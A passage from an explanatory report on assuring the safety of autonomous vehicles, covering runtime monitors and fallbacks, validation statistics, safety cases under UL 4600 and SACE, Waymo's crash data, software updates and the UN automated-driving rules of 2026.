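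An input's unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. The shuttle can drive safely past a carnival float it has never seen, but it can miss a woman against low sun despite plenty of low sun in its training data. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) instead uses a drone's uncertainty about its decisions to predict whether a flight is becoming unsafe. This prediction can only be a probability, because the same simulated flight can pass in one run and fail in another.

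Nesti and colleagues mention monitors for unfamiliar inputs but leave them to future work, and *Synergistic Simplex* notes that uncertainty estimates provide no firm guarantee. On present evidence, it seems better for an alarm from such a monitor to slow the shuttle than to trigger emergency braking.

### A monitor with the same blind spots

If the shuttle's monitor takes its list of objects from the network that missed the woman, it will not brake for her. *Synergistic Simplex* proves more generally that if the monitor and the learned detector share a processing step, one fault in that step can make both fail.

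The monitor in that design therefore has its own obstacle detector, which groups lidar measurements by geometry and uses no learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *c*

where *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose that for the shuttle this guarantees detection of an object 1 m tall at up to 20 m, and of one 40 cm tall at up to 5 m. With a limiter that prevents further acceleration, the shuttle can drive at 10 m/s and still stop for a standing child. To be sure of stopping for a small dog, it would have to drive at 5 m/s.

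This guarantee applies only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a woman who steps into the road, the most important case at the crossing. The monitor is allowed to use the learned model's lane positions because, according to the paper, lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. In the tests, however, a single model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so a developer would need evidence that the two kinds of detection don't fail together.

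The monitor also needs protection from faults in the other software. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated compartments on one chip. If the network's compartment crashes or delivers its output late, the monitor can still switch to the fallback. They demonstrated the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

### When the fallback causes trouble

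Stopping is the obvious fallback for a shuttle, but it can be dangerous on tram tracks or in the path of an ambulance. If a whole fleet stops, it can block a city's streets, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. Aircraft cannot stop. ASTM therefore allows several fallbacks and requires a priority scheme for choosing between them, for example by lowest risk.

Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. If the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, a following driver with the response time and braking of the UN's model for cut-ins (1.15 seconds and 7.6 m/s²) needs a gap of about 8 m to avoid hitting it. The developer therefore has to weigh the risk of needless interventions against the collisions prevented.

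Handing over to a person takes longer still. If a supervisor needs five seconds to understand the situation, the shuttle travels 50 m in that time, so the supervisor can't be the fallback for a pedestrian at the kerb. A person is more useful when there is time for a warning. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that alerts test pilots before a safety violation and whose alarm is calibrated on simulated flights.

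Frequent switching, which engineers call chattering, is a different problem. Suppose the monitor takes over when the shuttle is 19 m from an obstacle that the planner has not detected. By the time the fallback has slowed the shuttle to 5 m/s, 6.5 m remain and the formula requires only 6.35 m. The monitor returns control, the planner accelerates, and the monitor must brake again. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it, such as an extra 5 m of distance. Singletary and colleagues instead blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit.

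Neither remedy gets the shuttle past the obstacle. In a separate test of *Synergistic Simplex*, the monitor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could use it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving monitors focus on immediate matters such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

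The fallback can also fail. Across all the drone swarm experiments, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, each time briefly and by less than 1% of a drone's diameter. In all five, the filter had no safe move left and chose the least bad one. Four of the five happened in traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the paper describes designing a filter that is safe even in jams as an open problem.

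A developer therefore has to validate the monitor and the fallback as thoroughly as any other safety-critical part. If the shuttle's monitor recognises 99% of dangerous approaches in time and the fallback copes with 99% of those, about one dangerous approach in 50 still ends in a collision. Demonstrating either figure with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, covering empty and full shuttles on wet and dry roads. A fallback that seldom operates can also break down without anyone noticing, so the operator should trigger it each day before the first passengers board.

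## Combining the evidence into a safety case and keeping it valid

The developer of the hypothetical shuttle now has a proof about stopping, test-track results, simulated failure rates and a monitor that works on the road. A town council wants to know whether the shuttle may carry passengers, and none of these is enough on its own to decide that. A safety case combines them as evidence, with claims about the system and arguments for why the evidence supports those claims.

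Safety cases predate driverless vehicles. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and from 1992 British law required operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators, who had previously mostly followed prescribed rules, now had to explain why their own platforms were safe. Safety cases suit autonomous systems because nobody can write a complete list of rules for them.

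### A small safety case for the shuttle

Suppose the top claim is that, on its route and within its operational design domain, the shuttle hits a person on fewer than one in 100,000 crossings. This figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real authority would probably demand a much lower rate, because a shuttle that passes 300 crossings a day would reach the limit with about one collision a year.

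| Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption that links it to the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The shuttle stops within 15 m if its network reports a person within 0.3 seconds | Its speed is at most 10 m/s and its brakes perform as specified |
| Track tests | The brakes perform as specified, and engineers know how often the simulation is wrong | The dummy looks and moves enough like a person |
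| Simulation | The shuttle hits few of the people who step out dangerously close, and hardly anyone else | The simulated encounters resemble those on the route |
| Field data | Someone steps out dangerously close about once in 10,000 crossings | People will behave next year as they did during the observations |

By the earlier figures, the shuttle still hits someone in about 4.5% of dangerous emergences after the developer has repaired every failure found in simulation. Dangerous emergences occur at a rate of 0.0001 per crossing, so they lead to 0.0001 × 0.045, or 4.5 collisions per million crossings. The target allows ten per million, which leaves 5.5 for ordinary crossings. To show with 95% confidence that ordinary crossings stay within that limit, the developer needs about 545,000 simulated ordinary crossings without a failure.

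The margin is less secure than it looks because the 4.5% rests on only 20 track runs. Their confidence interval extends to 22.5%, so emergences alone could exceed twice the target. Even with five failures in 100 runs, the interval would extend to about 10%, which uses up the whole allowance. The case therefore does not yet support its top claim, and the developer needs more track runs.

Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though its evidence is accurate. For example, wet leaves might collect at the crossing in autumn, or most of the people who run out might be children shorter than the dummy. The developer has to answer each defeater with evidence or narrow the claim, such as by not running the shuttle when the nearby school lets out.

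Some of the evidence applies to only one location. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, requires a defined location for this reason, and gives a safety review of the route as an example of such evidence. If the shuttle moved to another town, its brake tests would still count, but the developer would have to observe the new streets to learn how often people step into the road.

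### UL 4600 and SACE

Two documents give developers more detailed guidance. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. It sets out what a safety case must address and leaves the methods to the developer. Much of it is a list of prompts, such as hazards and common mistakes, that the developer must consider or justify leaving out. It also requires assessment by people independent of the development team. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for road tests, so two developers with very different crash rates could both conform to it.

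SACE, which Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues at the University of York published in 2022, is guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments. It divides the work into eight stages:

- describing the operating context
- identifying hazardous scenarios
- defining a safe operating concept
- setting safety requirements
- assuring the design
- managing hazardous failures
- assuring behaviour outside the intended context
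- verifying the system.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. The shuttle's rule for passing parked vans would belong to the safe operating concept, and its response to sudden fog would belong to the stage on behaviour outside the intended context. For the pedestrian network, SACE relies on AMLAS, York's procedure for learned components.

SACE and UL 4600 fit together fairly well. SACE gives a team an order of work, and the prompts in UL 4600 are a good way to check for omissions afterwards. An assessor can't use either one to determine whether 20 track runs are enough.

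### Testing the prediction in service

The formula for road mileage also applies to crossings. Using field data alone, the operator needs about 300,000 crossings without a collision (−ln(0.05)/0.00001) to support a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Ten shuttles would take 100 days to complete them.

This test is hard to pass. A shuttle with 4.5 collisions per million crossings, less than half the rate the target allows, has only a 26% chance of completing 300,000 crossings without a collision. A single collision raises the requirement to about 474,000 crossings in total. A first month with or without a collision therefore would not prove the prediction wrong or right.

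Other field data can test the assumptions much sooner. If people step out dangerously close to a shuttle once in 10,000 crossings, the ten shuttles should record about 30 such events in 100 days. If they record 60, the predicted collision rate doubles, even if every shuttle stopped in time. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim, so the developer can see from a breach which part of the safety case is in doubt. A claim about Waymo's cars was disproved in this way when they passed stopped school buses, although nobody was hurt.

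Choosing good indicators takes research. The European Commission analysed 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An autonomous vehicle that reacts faster than these human drivers could follow more closely at the same risk, so its developer would need to set thresholds for that vehicle.

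### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The figure of 300,000 crossings does not account for anything the developer learned before the service began. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the field data arrive, and then updates it with those data. But nobody knows enough to specify the whole prior, and one whose shape is chosen for convenience can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

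Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, apply a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the assessor has a probability *θ* that the shuttle's collision rate is no higher than *ε*, and wants to claim that it is no higher than *p*, where *p* is larger than *ε*. The least favourable prior puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, because those two rates are the hardest to tell apart from a record without collisions. After *n* crossings without a collision, the probability that the claim is true is at least

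*θ*e^(−*nε*) / (*θ*e^(−*nε*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*np*))

For *p* = 1 in 100,000, the table shows how many crossings without a collision bring this to 95%.

| Belief before service | Crossings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% that the rate is at most 1 in a million | 83,000 |
| 80% that the rate is at most 1 in a million | 173,000 |
| 50% that the rate is at most 1 in a million | 327,000 |
| 90% that the rate is at most 1 in 200,000 | 149,000 |
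| 90% that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | No number is enough |

With a strong prior, the operator needs little more than a quarter of the original 300,000 crossings, but with even odds the method requires more than 300,000. The two figures of 95% mean different things, because the ordinary calculation's 95% means only that a shuttle at the limit would have had a 5% chance of such a clean record. The result in the bottom row arises because, although 90% confidence in the target itself is high, the remaining 10% could all lie just above the target, where a shuttle would produce practically the same record as one exactly on it.

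Collisions make the method even stricter. After one collision, the assessor must also state the lowest believable collision rate. Otherwise, the least favourable prior could put the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which the collision would rule out. If the lowest believable rate is 1 in 10 million, the requirement in the top row rises from 83,000 crossings to about 541,000.

The prior must come from the safety case. The shuttle's present case cannot justify the top row, because its track results are consistent with a rate above the target. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier knowledge helps substantially if the design gives strong grounds for expecting safety before road tests begin. They also warn against extrapolating from a falling number of takeovers by human test drivers, which is worth repeating to investors because they often see graphs of this trend.

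### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

Waymo has the best-documented field record. Its online safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
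|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

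Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies between cities mostly because the human crash rate used as the benchmark varies. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Some of the variation in the human rate must reflect real differences in traffic, but some could reflect differences in how police record crashes.

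Waymo carried out this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can check. An outside comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an earlier study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers overall. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Quartz (2026) mentions that the reinsurer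 Swiss Re collaborated on part of Waymo's research, so not all the outside evidence is fully independent.

Jang compared the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. The study covers all operators that report to the federal regulator, but Waymo accounts for most of its driverless crashes. Turns across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, whereas human-driven vehicles strike and are struck equally often. These results fit Waymo's own figures, which show reductions of over 95% in intersection and single-vehicle injury crashes but only 48% in front-to-rear injury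 crashes. Jang's method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

The same study found a problem with injury comparisons. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. In the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably also inflate Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. They have much less effect on the count of airbag deployments, and none on the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

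Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A vehicle can beat that average and still do worse than a careful driver, the standard several regulations use. Quartz also reports that analysts have reservations because Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. None of these results automatically applies to another company's cars or to the shuttle.

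Waymo's data are not yet sufficient to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The company groups deaths with serious injuries, and the three crashes in that group are too few to analyse separately. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, based on the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on all kinds of road. A single death over that distance would give a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate is well within that range. A lower rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove it.

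### What a software update does to old evidence

Waymo had driven 170.7 million of its miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. The fleet's software changed repeatedly as the miles accumulated, so the current version has driven only some of them.

Strictly speaking, each update creates a new system with no field record. If the shuttle's operator installed new software every month, its ten vehicles would complete about 90,000 crossings between updates. That would support a claim of at most one collision in 30,000 crossings, however many years the service ran. Developers therefore have to decide which evidence is still valid after an update. They use change impact analysis, following the links in the safety case from the changed component to every claim that depends on it.

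| Change to the shuttle | Evidence that should still count | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian network | Brake tests and the proof of stopping distance | Detection tests, closed-loop simulations and a random sample of track runs |
| New brake pads | Detection tests | Brake tests, and any runs whose outcome depends on braking |
| New simulator version | Track and field data | The comparison with track tests, then the simulated failure rate |
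| Second route | Brake tests and most detection tests | Hazards of the new streets and how often people step out |

The analysis depends on how complete and accurate the links are. For example, a retrained network might take slightly longer to run and delay the monitor on the same computer, but a table of this kind would not show that effect unless an engineer had recorded the dependency. Developers therefore usually also rerun a broad set of simulations after any change, including tests that seem unrelated.

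A software update can introduce new failures even if it reduces the total, so comparing totals is not enough. Suppose the old software fails 450 of 10,000 simulated emergences and the new software fails 400. The update may have repaired 200 failures and introduced 150. Engineers can find the new failures by running both versions on identical scenarios, and then investigate them. After that, the operator can install the update on one shuttle and watch its indicators before updating the other nine.

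*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that carrying the old field record over to a new version, on the assumption that it is no worse, can give too much confidence even if the new version really is better. Suppose an assessor thinks the old shuttle's collision rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000 crossings. If the assessor uses the same odds for the new version, 50,000 crossings without a collision raise the probability of the lower rate to over 99%. But suppose the update has improved the higher rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, which still misses the target and is much harder to detect in 50,000 crossings. The correct probability of the lower rate is then only 72%.

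### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted on matching sets of rules under two agreements with partly different members. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

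The forms of the rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Both forms require manufacturers to

- run an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures by which a company controls risk, for as long as the product is in use
- present a safety case that covers the whole driving task
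- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, with credible virtual tools
- monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety.

Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, according to UN News. According to an official report of a March meeting, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, may combine several methods, and need not prefer any particular one. Under the 1958 agreement, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the 1998 agreement, a designated assessor can review it, depending on the country, according to Inside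 Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News said roughly one month after the vote, while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP, the agency behind the CTV report, that he expected January 2027. The official documents support January for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UNECE status report of 17 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the possible date as 28 January 2027, six months after the UN received the text.

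The global technical regulation, by contrast, binds no manufacturer until a country puts it into national law, although GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the countries voted to establish it in June. Canada, for example, would have to write it into its own safety standards, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US regulator has so far only begun to update its voluntary guidance. Safety cases are among the proposed topics, and the regulator is accepting comments until July 2027.

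Officials are already working on amendments. British officials found that Regulation No. 185 has some requirements without assessment instructions and some assessment instructions that match no requirement. Japan wants to examine whether end-to-end systems need their own provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and such a plan would have helped during the San Francisco power cut.

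The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, including data, training and changes, partly so that authorities do not have to re-approve each updated model. This aim is reasonable, because re-approving every monthly update would be slow. But networks produced by the same process can have different defects, so some tests of each version would still be necessary. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

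### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, in which they look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. In her view, safety analysis should instead try to show how the system could cause harm. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, is an example. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that its preparation had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

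Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes a search for its own faults. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends looking for defeaters and recording how the developer dealt with each. UL 4600's prompts and independent assessment serve a similar purpose. These remedies are sensible, but the Nimrod safety case had also been through independent review, so they work only if reviewers have the time and authority to reject a case.

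Critics also object that a safety case seldom indicates how much confidence its conclusion deserves. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten are true is 60% if they are independent and between 50% and 95% if they are not. A reader who sees ten well-supported claims may assume a higher probability. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate overall confidence, but *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that the proposals it reviewed can give implausible results. For now it seems best to calculate confidence where there are data, as with the shuttle's collision rate, and to state openly that the rest is judgement.

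The objection that developers choose their own evidence is harder to answer, because even a mandatory report is shaped by whoever writes it. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the operators' written accounts and compared the results with separate records of where the vehicles made contact. Those records showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the accounts.

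A developer has to supply most of the evidence because nobody else has the vehicle, the data or the simulator, but the assessor can still choose part of it. For example, the developer could submit a fixed version of the shuttle's software. The assessor would then pick 100 simulated passes at random and watch the developer repeat them on the track.
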